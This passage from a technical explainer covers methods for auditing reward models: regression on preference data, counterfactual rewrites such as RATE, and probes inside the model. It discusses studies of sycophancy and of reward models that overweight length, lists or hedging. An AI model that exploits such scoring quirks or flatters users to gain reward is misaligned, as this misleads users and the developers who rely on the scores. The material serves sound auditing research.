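If "normalise" here means scaling to a standard deviation of 1, a length advantage of one standard deviation gives one of two evenly matched chatbots a 56 per cent chance of winning. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for length or something that comes with it. The correction also moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and sentiment to the measured features.

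Agreement with the user is harder to count. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to answer 24 questions about each of 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworker preferences. The questions included which response was more truthful, which was funnier, and which agreed better with the user's stated views. Each answer became +1, −1 or 0. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these values, with a prior that pulls every weight towards zero unless the data support it.

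The fit predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, compared with about 72 per cent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature moved a response's chance of being chosen more than about 6 points from 50 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

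These findings describe the crowdworkers. Anthropic trained the reward model behind Claude 2 partly on these data, but when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. The weight raters gave to agreement therefore poorly predicted how selecting responses with that reward model would affect sycophancy.

In both of these studies, someone had to think of the features first. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them from the responses. The method uses a text-embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a vector of 1,536 numbers, subtracts one vector from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a vector through a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.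 This one has 32 features, with about four active per pair.

The features are only numbers at that point, so GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of what separates the responses. A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues check the description by correlating these labels with the feature's actual values. They keep the features with a statistically significant correlation, about 20 of the 32 in a typical data set, and regress the human votes on each one separately, controlling for the difference in word count.

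They did this for seven preference data sets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. In the Chatbot Arena data, a refusal lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Some preferences changed direction between data sets. Flippant jokes, for example, raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in hh-rlhf.

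The same approach works when the preferences come from a judge model. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several methods of extracting features from embeddings and finds that sparse autoencoders produce substantially more interpretable features than the alternatives.

### How quality becomes a weight on length

The main weakness of regression appears even in a simple invented case. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on quality, so that $R = Q$. Length $L$ has no effect on the score, but better responses tend to be longer. Quality and length each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

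An auditor who regresses the score on length alone gets a weight of $\mathrm{Cov}(R,L)/\mathrm{Var}(L) = 0.5$. The reward model appears to add half a point for each standard deviation of length, when it actually adds nothing for length. This is omitted-variable bias. Adding an exact measurement of quality to the regression removes the bias and gives weights of 1 on quality and 0 on length.

Nobody has an exact measurement of quality, however. Suppose the auditor has a label $M = Q + e$, where the error $e$ is random and also has a variance of 1. The variance of $M$ is then 2, and least squares chooses the weight $a$ on the label and the weight $b$ on length to satisfy

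$$2a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.5a + b = 0.5.$$

The solution is $a = 0.43$ and $b = 0.29$. Controlling for the noisy label removes only part of the effect of quality, and the rest still correlates with length, so length gets a weight again.

| Features in the fit | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.50 |
| Length and exact quality | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Length and noisy quality | 0.43 | 0.29 |

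If the quality label has error variance $v$, the false weight on length is $0.5v/(0.75+v)$. At $v = 0.25$, the label correlates with true quality at 0.89, which is better than most auditors can expect, and the false weight is still 0.125.

Collecting more data does not correct the error in the estimated weight on length. If all the variables are normally distributed, 150 responses give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.40 for that weight, and 15,000 responses give 0.27 to 0.30, so the larger sample only narrows the interval around a wrong value.

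In the example above, a large data set does not remove the bias. This matters for the sycophancy result because Sharma and colleagues accept that GPT-4's labels contain some errors but do not consider them a significant issue, given the size of their data set. Users' beliefs are often true, so responses that agree with the user are probably truthful more often than not. If GPT-4 makes errors when labelling truthfulness, some of the raters' preference for truth will be counted in the weight on agreement. Errors in the agreement label have the opposite effect, since random noise in a feature normally shrinks that feature's own weight, so the net direction of the bias is unclear. Sharma and colleagues found similar results with labels from Claude 2, which makes it less likely that one labeller's quirks produced the finding. But if both models often mislabel false claims, both sets of labels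 would produce much the same bias.

Overweighting is measured as the difference between the reward model's weight on a feature and the raters' weight, so errors that are the same in both cancel. Suppose the raters' scores and the reward model's scores depend only on quality, and to the same degree. Fitting both on the same responses with the same noisy quality label gives each a false weight of 0.29 on length, and the difference is correctly zero. The errors no longer cancel if the two respond to quality differently. A reward model with $R = 0.5Q$ would get a false weight of 0.14, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it underweights length by 0.14 compared with the raters.

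A false weight can also make a reward model worse if a developer tries to correct for it. Lamparth and colleagues describe corrections that estimate the reliance on a feature and subtract its contribution from the score. In the example, this would turn $R = Q$ into $Q - 0.29L$, so a reward model that had treated length correctly would now penalise it.

### Correlated, missing and uneven effects

Features that nearly always occur together cause a different problem, imprecise weights. If two features correlate at 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The regression still estimates the sum of the two weights quite precisely, but it can't separate their individual effects. Sharma and colleagues labelled agreement with views the user stated separately from agreement with views the user only implied, but reported the combined effect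 because the two estimates had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair. In a fit with only those two features, that correlation would widen the intervals by only about 5 per cent, so errors in the labels were probably the bigger risk.

Leaving a feature off the list is a more serious problem. The 24 questions in the sycophancy study do not include length. The nearest are whether a response is concise and whether it is rigorous and exhaustive, so any preference for length itself would appear only as weight on other features. Sharma and colleagues removed each feature in turn and refitted the model, and matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top every time. This suggests that omitting a feature similar to the listed ones would not change the result much, but a missing feature more closely tied to agreement than any of the 24 could still explain it.

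LMSYS's regression partly controls for quality by giving each chatbot its own coefficient, which absorbs the average quality of that chatbot's answers. Quality can then affect the weight on length only through differences between answers from the same chatbot. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena, which now runs the site, similarly warns that answers with positive sentiment may also be better ones. An auditor of a reward model could use the same method by giving each language model that wrote responses its own coefficient.

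Movva and colleagues control for length but otherwise fit one feature at a time, so two features that occur together can both get credit for the same effect. In one of the cases they checked for this, Chatbot Arena voters still preferred sexual content after they adjusted for refusals. The descriptions are another source of uncertainty, because each weight belongs to an autoencoder feature that its description only approximates. The average correlation between feature and description was 0.33, but that seems to include the features they discarded, so the descriptions of the ones they kept are presumably more accurate.

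Auditors can estimate how much a feature list misses from the accuracy of its predictions. On average, the autoencoder's features achieved 67 per cent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance, but on hh-rlhf they achieved only 30 per cent. Predictions from GPT-4's labels had come within a percentage point of a much larger reward model's accuracy on the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. The comparison is loose because the samples and accuracy measures differ. One plausible reason for the gap is that GPT-4 read the prompt and could judge relevance and truthfulness, while the autoencoder received only the responses. Even accurate predictions don't validate the individual weights, because the same total can be divided among correlated features in many ways.

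A straight-line fit can miss a curved effect entirely. Suppose a reward model scores 300-word answers highest and takes off a point for every 100 words above or below that. For responses spread evenly between 100 and 500 words, the fitted weight on length is zero, even though padding a 300-word answer to 500 words lowers its score by two points. The auditor can catch this by plotting the scores against length. LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths, which assumes a particular curve, since an extra 20 tokens then counts 17 times as much in a 20-token answer as in a 500-token one.

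Some effects exist only on some prompts, like the bonus for lists in the kettle and film example. In the Community Alignment data set, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points. When they read the responses, the reason appeared to be that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seemed unlikely, since the annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including on questions about it. Auditors can let a weight vary with the prompt by adding products of features and prompt types to the regression, but 24 features and ten prompt types already make 240 weights.

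A weight fitted to votes also averages over the people who voted. In the same data set, the annotators as a group strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. If auditors use the average as the intended weight, a reward model that matches it exactly will still be wrong for those people.

### Where regression is still useful

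Regression works well as a screen because it can test dozens of features on existing data and pick out a few for closer study. One example is the penalty on refusals in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues found that the pairs behind it often contained a correct refusal of a toxic request and an unsafe answer, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A reward model they trained on the original votes chose the right response in only 8.9 per cent of the safety cases in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would give 25 per cent. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss on other tests. This showed that the feature affected what the reward model learnt, which the regression alone could not have established. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature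 even if that feature does not cause people's preferences.

Large samples also let regression detect small effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes on 100 pairs per feature, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way for a preference rate near 50 per cent. With 15,000 pairs that differ on the feature, the margin is 0.8 points. Small preferences matter if training can exploit them on every response. However, this margin covers only sampling error, and an omitted variable can easily produce an effect of that size.

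Another advantage of regression is that it uses responses as a language model originally wrote them, with features in their natural combinations. This makes it suitable for questions about which kinds of existing response score well. A rewritten response may contain traces of the rewriter's style, which may affect the reward model's score.

A screen can also miss a real weight. If the score in the earlier example were $Q - 0.5L$, the reward model would penalise length, but a regression on length alone would give a coefficient of zero, because quality rises with length by enough to cancel the penalty. A small coefficient is therefore not enough to rule out a feature that an auditor has other reasons to suspect, such as user complaints about long-winded answers.

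## Rewriting responses to change one feature

An auditor who suspects that a reward model gives a feature too much weight can edit responses to change only that feature, then score them again. Unlike with a regression, the auditor doesn't have to list everything else that might affect the score, because anything the edit doesn't change is the same in both versions. Such an edit is easy to make when the feature is a closing phrase, but very hard when it is helpfulness.

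### Fixed edits

The simplest edit is a template, a fixed string that a script adds to every response, such as Fein and colleagues' hedge, "I'm not entirely sure". A template takes almost no effort to apply, anyone can repeat the test exactly, and the two versions of each response differ only in the string.

However, a weight measured with one string may not apply to the feature in general. Wang and colleagues found that their Skywork reward model scores answers to Python debugging questions higher when language models rewrite them to end with "Hope this helps!" The reward model might favour friendliness, sign-offs of any kind, or just these three words. An auditor who wants to measure the weight on friendliness should try many wordings and report how much the effect varies.

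Adding a fixed string can also make a response inconsistent. If an auditor adds a hedge before a confidently worded proof, the reward model may score the response lower because of the inconsistency rather than the hedge.

Adding a sentence can also change more than the feature the auditor means to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the feature is answering the question directly before giving context. A language model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer that said cattle have wings, and the score rose by 2.7 points. But the new sentence also gave the answer a clear, correct statement. When the language model moved the direct statement in a good answer to a later sentence, the score fell by only 1.3 points.

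Templates can also make only a narrow range of changes. They can't remove a feature from a response that already has it, and adding a fixed string can't make a whole answer simpler or more polite.

### One rewrite by a language model

A language model can edit in both directions and adapt the edit to the text. The auditor labels each response as having the feature ($w=1$) or lacking it ($w=0$), and tells the model to switch the feature and change nothing else. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for the rewrite of response $y$ that should have feature value $w$. The single-rewrite estimate of the feature's effect on one response is then

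$$\tilde{\delta} = \begin{cases} R(x,y) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w=1,\\ R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,y) & \text{if } w=0. \end{cases}$$

In both cases this is the score with the feature minus the score without it.

An ideal rewrite is the response the same writer would have produced in the same circumstances if one feature alone had been different. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such ideal rewrites intractable and treats rewrites by language models as approximations of them.

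The errors in these approximations can be large. In another example from He and colleagues, the prompt is "Why are waves always on land?" and the feature is inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. The score rose by 2.5 points when the language model added this invitation to a poor answer, but the language model also deleted a stray question about water waves on the moon, which may explain part of the rise. Removing a similar invitation from a better answer lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

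*VoirDire* (2026), which describes a method for combining the verdicts of judge models, separates two kinds of rewriting error. The rewriter may accidentally change the quality the judge is supposed to assess, or some other feature. Checks on the rewrites should keep both kinds of error small relative to the intended change, which is hard for small weights. A side effect worth 0.1 points would barely affect Wang and colleagues' estimate of −2.20 for emojis on mixed prompts, but it would be five times as large as their estimate of 0.02 for lists.

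### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by adding a second rewrite, in a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). The language model rewrites each response to switch the feature, then rewrites the result to switch it back. The auditor compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's. If the language model always fixes typos, for example, neither rewrite has any, so typos can't cause a difference between their scores.

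In an invented example, the feature adds 0.4 points to the score, typos subtract 0.9, and the rewriter always fixes typos. The original response has both the feature and typos.

| Version | Feature | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Rewritten to remove the feature | No | No | 1.5 |
| Rewritten again to restore it | Yes | No | 1.9 |

With one rewrite, the estimated effect is $1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the feature appears to lower the score. With two rewrites, the estimate is $1.9 - 1.5 = +0.4$, which is correct.

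RATE averages these differences separately for the $n_1$ responses that originally had the feature and the $n_0$ that lacked it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

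The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the feature's average effect among the $n_1$ responses that have it, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is its average effect among the $n_0$ responses that lack it. The overall average treatment effect (ATE) weights the two by group size, $\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}} = (n_1\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}} + n_0\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}})/(n_1+n_0)$.

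In the kettle and film example, lists mostly appear where they raise the score, so the ATT is 1.5 points, while the ATU is only 0.07. Removing the existing lists would lower those responses' scores by 1.5 points on average, but adding lists to all the other responses would barely raise their average score. The ATU is more relevant to an auditor worried that training will spread a feature to responses that now lack it.

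A single rewrite can give the correct overall average even when it is wrong for both groups. Suppose the typo example also includes a response that has typos, lacks the feature and scores 0.6. Adding the feature and fixing the typos raises its score to 1.9, so the single-rewrite estimate is $+1.3$. The average of $-0.5$ and $+1.3$ is $0.4$, the true effect. The errors cancel only because the two groups are the same size and have equally many typos. If 80 per cent of the responses had the feature, the average would be $-0.14$. In Reber and colleagues' tests where the true effect was known, typos occurred in only one of the groups, and the double rewrite stayed close to the true effect while the single rewrite did not.

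The extra rewrite also lets the auditor check whether the rewriter changed only the feature. If it did, switching the feature back should restore the original score. In the illustration, the score instead goes from 1.0 to 1.9 because the rewriter fixed the typos. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o switch the sentiment of responses from hh-rlhf and then switch it back, the scores did not return to their original distribution.

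### What the double rewrite assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct effect on average, and that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, if two main assumptions hold. They divide a response's other properties into those a rewrite never changes, $Z$, and those it might change, $\xi$. The assumptions are:

1. After any rewrite, $\xi$ follows the same distribution, whether the rewriter was adding the feature or removing it.
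2. The score is a sum, $R = R_{W,Z}(x,w,z) + R_{\xi}(x,\xi)$, so a side effect changes the score by the same amount with or without the feature.

In the proof, the second assumption makes the difference between the two rewrites' scores equal to the effect of the feature plus a difference between two values of $R_\xi$. The first assumption gives those two values the same average, so their difference averages to zero. Reber and colleagues describe these assumptions as sufficient, and offer the theorem mainly to show that imperfect rewrites can work.

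Some side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks the first assumption. Suppose a rewriter adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a response positive and removes them whenever it makes one negative. RATE's estimate of the effect of sentiment would include the effect of the exclamation marks. Comparing the scores before and after both rewrites would not reveal the problem, because switching the sentiment back would also restore the original punctuation.

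He and colleagues provide some evidence that errors depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes a feature. They asked GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to rate rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the requested change and preserving everything else. With plain instructions, rewrites that added a feature scored 9.4 with both raters, while those that removed one scored 8.0 with GPT-5-mini and 8.4 with GPT-4.1-mini. The rewriter always added features to the lower-scoring response of a pair and removed them from the higher-scoring one, so some of the difference may come from the texts. The ratings also don't measure how much the errors affected the reward.

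Their own procedure narrows the gap. A language model first confirms that the feature distinguishes the two responses and extracts the phrases that show it. The rewriter then makes its edits around those phrases. This raised the ratings for removal to 9.3 and 9.2. The procedure discards features that are unclear or present in both responses, so some of the improvement may come from easier edits. GPT-5-mini also rated its own rewrites. Still, keeping edits local should reduce side effects, and an auditor could use this procedure for both rewrites in RATE.

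The first assumption also fails if errors accumulate, because RATE compares a text that has been rewritten once with one that has been rewritten twice. Suppose each rewrite loses detail, which lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and the true effect of the feature is 0.4. For responses that originally had the feature, the version with the feature has been rewritten twice, so the estimate falls to 0.2. For the rest, the version without the feature has been rewritten twice, so the estimate rises to 0.6. The auditor might conclude that the feature affects the two groups differently when it doesn't.

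Wang and colleagues avoid this imbalance by making both versions directly from the original, one with the feature and one without, so each goes through the rewriter once. Like RATE, this takes two rewrites per response. However, a rewriter asked to add a feature that is already there might return the text unchanged, typos included, and the comparison would then be the same as with a single rewrite.

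If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the effect in rewritten text, which may differ from the effect in the originals. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to a formal tone only in responses without typos. RATE would then report a positive effect of formality even for a data set full of typos, where formality doesn't raise the score. This may not matter much if the policy writes clean text anyway, but it does if the auditor wants to explain the scores of the original responses.

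### Length and other hard cases

Length is hard to isolate because a writer can make an answer longer by repeating the same points in more words or by adding new points, and a good reward model should treat these differently. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and define each feature by the instructions they give the rewriter. For length, they told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. A rewriter that follows this faithfully can lengthen an answer only by padding it, so the result provides little evidence about how the reward model scores answers that are longer because they contain more.

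One of their examples is an answer from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, about why shaking your limbs after stretching feels good. The original has about 70 words. It was rewritten to nearly 120 words, and that version was then shortened to about 55. ArmoRM, an open-weight reward model, scored the three versions 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, in that order. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that extra length raises the score by 0.013, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it lowers the score by 0.011. The second result seems more believable because the longer version adds almost nothing except repetition, and the final version makes the same points more neatly than the original. However, the two comparisons cover different ranges of length.

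Reber and colleagues also report the scores of eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers. The single-rewrite effect of length is positive for all eight and averages 0.019, while the double-rewrite effect is positive for five and averages 0.002. Lengthening the four short answers and then shortening them again raised their scores by 0.025 on average, so much of the single-rewrite effect probably comes from GPT-4o's tidier writing. Shortening the four long answers and then lengthening them again lowered their scores by 0.009, perhaps because the second rewrite didn't restore all the lost detail. Eight answers are too few to estimate an average effect, but they show how the two methods can produce different estimates.

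Losing detail is a bigger problem for helpfulness. One response in the HelpSteer data set lists five hit songs from the 2000s. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by cutting it to one sentence that names no songs. When told to make that sentence helpful again, it wrote a friendly introduction to a list but no list. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.009 if it is compared with the second rewrite. The larger figure is surely closer to the truth here, because the second rewrite isn't helpful either and so hardly differs from the first in the feature under test.

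In another case, GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make the summary helpful again, it instead asked the user for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040, so by the double-rewrite estimate, helpfulness slightly lowers the score. Seven of the eight HelpSteer responses printed for this feature started out helpful. Across all eight, including this one, the average effect of helpfulness is 0.033 with one rewrite and 0.004 with two.

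An auditor can avoid most of this loss by starting with responses that lack the feature, so that the rewriter first adds material and then removes it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also started from such responses when they built the pairs that people voted on. But a rewriter can add more than the intended feature. In their example, a longer answer about exercise was supposed to be wordier, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, none of which is in the short version. People and reward models judged the same pairs, so comparing their judgments is still fair, but the result applies to padding and new content combined.

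The best way to test for length is probably to run two audits, one with an instruction to pad responses without adding information and one with an instruction to add relevant information. A reward model that favours longer responses only when they add relevant information may be doing what its designers want.

Some features don't apply to every response. A neutral answer about bouillabaisse was labeled "negative" and scored 0.100. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive, which scored 0.102. It then rewrote that version to be negative, calling the soup "a disappointing example", and the score fell to 0.051. The effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 with a single rewrite and 0.052 with a double rewrite. The second figure is larger because the final version is far more negative than the original. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples of the rewrites. They acknowledge that there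 is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so the check depends on judgment.

### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several of the top reward models on RewardBench and compared its estimates with naive ones, which are the difference in average score between responses with and without a feature. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

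Reber and colleagues attribute the gap to correlations between features in the data. On this view, longer answers score well mostly because they are better in other ways, and the apparent length bias of these reward models may be mainly an artefact. Other work disputes that the bias is an artefact. Correlated features surely explain part of the gap, but the hard cases suggest that flaws in the rewrites also contribute. Padding adds less value than the extra material in a naturally long answer, and a rewriter that cannot restore lost content makes the effect of helpfulness look too small. The bouillabaisse example shows how RATE's estimates for sentiment could be larger than the naive ones, though Reber and colleagues try to use only data sets in which sentiment is well defined.

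The choice of method also affects whether a correction appears to have worked. The games company NCSOFT built a reward model to fix several suspected biases, including a preference for length, in the open-weight reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Naive estimates suggest a large improvement on length. RATE's estimates suggest a smaller improvement, and that the new model may penalise complexity, which NCSOFT did not intend. A developer who relied on naive estimates could easily have overcorrected.

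RATE is inexpensive. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite. Most auditors will probably spend more money on reading enough of the rewrites to trust them than on producing them.

### Explaining one comparison

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) study why a reward model preferred one particular response to another, which average effects don't explain. They use a language model to edit the responses along 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and informativeness, and check whether the reward model's preference flips. Edited responses that flip the preference are called counterfactuals, and those that leave it unchanged are called semifactuals. Together they show roughly which changes would have affected the decision.

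The response's lead and the attribute's weight both affect whether a preference flips. Suppose that making a response less clear lowers its score by 0.5. The preference flips if the response was ahead by 0.3 but not if it was ahead by 0.8, even though clarity has the same weight in both cases. But flips, like exchange rates, don't depend on a reward model's scale, so auditors can compare how often they occur in different reward models.

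He and colleagues tested such explanations by making two edits to each pair of responses. If an attribute explains the preference, adding it to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. GPT-4o chose three attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list for each of 300 pairs. Both scores moved as expected in only 19 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model. The researchers also trained a language model to write more specific explanations, using the results of these edits as feedback. Its explanations passed both tests in 38 to 48 per cent of cases.

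The comparison favours the trained model, because its training used the same kind of test. A bare attribute may also leave unclear whether the reward model prefers more or less of it. Even so, more than half of the trained model's explanations failed at least one of the two edits.

The rewriter may have caused some of those failures. In the typo illustration, removing a feature worth 0.4 points raised the score from 1.0 to 1.5 because the rewriter also fixed the typos, so the test would reject a correct explanation. The test does help avoid accepting a wrong one. If a rewriter improves everything it touches, removing a worthless feature will also raise the score, and the explanation will fail. Passing both edits is therefore fairly good evidence for an explanation, but one that fails may still be right.

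### Using several rewriters

Wang and colleagues rewrite responses with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because an effect that appears in all three models' rewrites is more likely to come from the feature than from one model's style. For the seven formatting features they tested first, the differences in score looked roughly consistent across the three.

Pooling the three sets of rewrites is not enough, because one rewriter with a strong quirk could make the average significant. Wang and colleagues pooled them in an early round, but in the final test they calculated a separate p-value for each rewriter and combined these with a partial conjunction test, which checks whether the effect holds for at least a set number of rewriters. The reward model significantly favoured 13 of the 17 features that reached the final test. The other four may have missed significance because this test also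 used new prompts and a strict threshold of 0.01, rather than because their effects depended on one rewriter.

Agreement among rewriters doesn't rule out errors they all share. In the typo example, three rewriters that fix typos would each give a single-rewrite estimate of −0.5, and the auditor would be confident in the wrong sign. Rewriting both versions removes this error. But if all three rewriters make positive text more detailed than negative text, the estimated effect of sentiment will include the effect of detail, however many rewriters the auditor adds.

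## Tracing the score inside the reward model

Rewriting responses tests a reward model from the outside, and the rewriter's errors can distort the result. If the model's parameters are public, an auditor can instead leave the response unchanged and trace the computation that produces the score. In most open-weight reward models, the last step of that computation is simple enough to decompose exactly.

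### Splitting the score into directions

The linear layer that produces the score is called the reward head. It multiplies each number in the network's internal state at the end of the response, the hidden state $h$, by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so that $R(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$. (Some heads also add a constant, which does not affect comparisons.)

A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1 in the same space as $h$, and $u^\top h$ measures how far the hidden state extends along it. For any complete set of perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$,

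$$R(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (w^\top u_j)\,(u_j^\top h).$$

The first factor is how many points the head adds to the score per unit of direction $j$, and the second is how many units of that direction the response has. A direction contributes nothing if either factor is zero.

In a hypothetical reward model with only two activation directions, activation along one increases with the response's length and activation along the other increases with its accuracy. The reward head adds one point to the score for each unit of activation along either direction.

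| Response | Length part | Accuracy part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careless | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Short and accurate | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The long response wins by one point, made up of $+2$ from length and $-1$ from accuracy. Without the length part, the short response would win 2 to 1.

The sum is exact for any set of perpendicular directions, but no direction in the network is labeled as the one for length. The auditor has to find a candidate and test it by removing it and rescoring the responses. If the direction carries the effect of length, removing it should shrink the length bias without making the reward model worse at ranking other responses.

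### Dividing the score among tokens

Token attribution gives each token of the response (a word or a piece of one) a share of the score. The network represents token $i$ as a vector $e_i$, and the gradient $\partial R/\partial e_i$ describes how the score responds to a tiny change in that vector. Multiplying the gradient by $e_i$ gives the attribution that takes the least compute, but the effect of a tiny change can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing the token.

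Integrated gradients address this by starting from a neutral baseline $e'$, such as a row of blank tokens, moving gradually to the real response, and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$A_i = (e_i - e'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial R}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + t(e - e')\big)\,dt.$$

The values $A_i$ add up to the difference in score between the response and the baseline. Shapley values, which come from game theory, also add up to such a difference. To compute them, the auditor deletes all the tokens, puts them back in random order, and records how much the score changes when token $i$ returns. The average change over all orders is that token's Shapley value. Even a 20-token response has more than two quintillion orders, so the auditor samples some of them.

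Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any response with at least two bullet markers, and a response has four. Deleting one marker doesn't change the score, so a method based on single deletions gives every marker zero. Shapley values give each marker 0.5, because the four are interchangeable and share the 2 points. With eight markers, each would get 0.25. The bonus is 2 points in both responses, but neither method gives any single token a value of 2.

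One token can also belong to several features. If the exclamation mark in "Great question!" gets a high value, the reward model may be rewarding enthusiasm, flattery or the punctuation itself. Every token adds to the response's length, and a missing hedge has no token to highlight. A highlighted token can therefore suggest which feature to test, but the auditor still needs many responses that vary the feature to measure its weight.

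### Building a probe and removing it

Fein and colleagues look for directions with difference-of-means probes. They collect hidden states $h^+$ from responses that have the feature and $h^-$ from matched responses that lack it, average each group, and scale the difference to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}.$$

For length, the two groups are the padded and concise correct solutions from Fein and colleagues' length test. For hedging, they are answers with the opening hedge and the same answers without it. For the position of an answer in a multiple-choice list, Fein and colleagues build a set of probes and make them perpendicular to one another.

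They then subtract from each hidden state the part that lies along the $K$ probes:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k^\top h)\,p_k.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, this is null-space projection, which removes all of that part. A smaller $\alpha$ removes only some of it. With a linear head and one probe, $w^\top(h - pp^\top h) = (w - pp^\top w)^\top h$, so removing the direction from every response has the same effect as changing the head so that the direction adds nothing to the score, and it requires no retraining.

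The result depends on how well the probe isolates length. In the two-direction example, suppose the padded responses used to build the probe were also more accurate, so that the probe was $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Removing it would change the head's coefficients from $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.12, 0.16)$. The bonus for length would become a small penalty, and the reward for accuracy would fall by 84 per cent. Building the probe from padded and concise versions of the same correct solution helps prevent this.

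The length probe worked well on most of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI penalized padded solutions. Removing the length signal raised its accuracy at preferring a padded correct solution to an incorrect one from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy with concise solutions barely changed. An older reward model built on DeBERTa favoured padded solutions. After removal, its accuracy with them fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, about the same as its accuracy with concise ones. A successful removal should cause this drop, because the earlier accuracy had come from the padding.

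Hedging a correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After removal, the drop was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the reward model. However, subtracting one direction is a blunt correction, since hedging has no single intended weight, and it also weakened the intended preference for a direct correct answer over a hedged one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Wang and colleagues searched for biases, had ranked the direct version higher on every mathematics question it could answer, but after removal it did so on only 59.9 per cent of them.

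Position bias was harder to remove. In multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model but rose from 7.6 to 7.7 for the Skywork Llama model.

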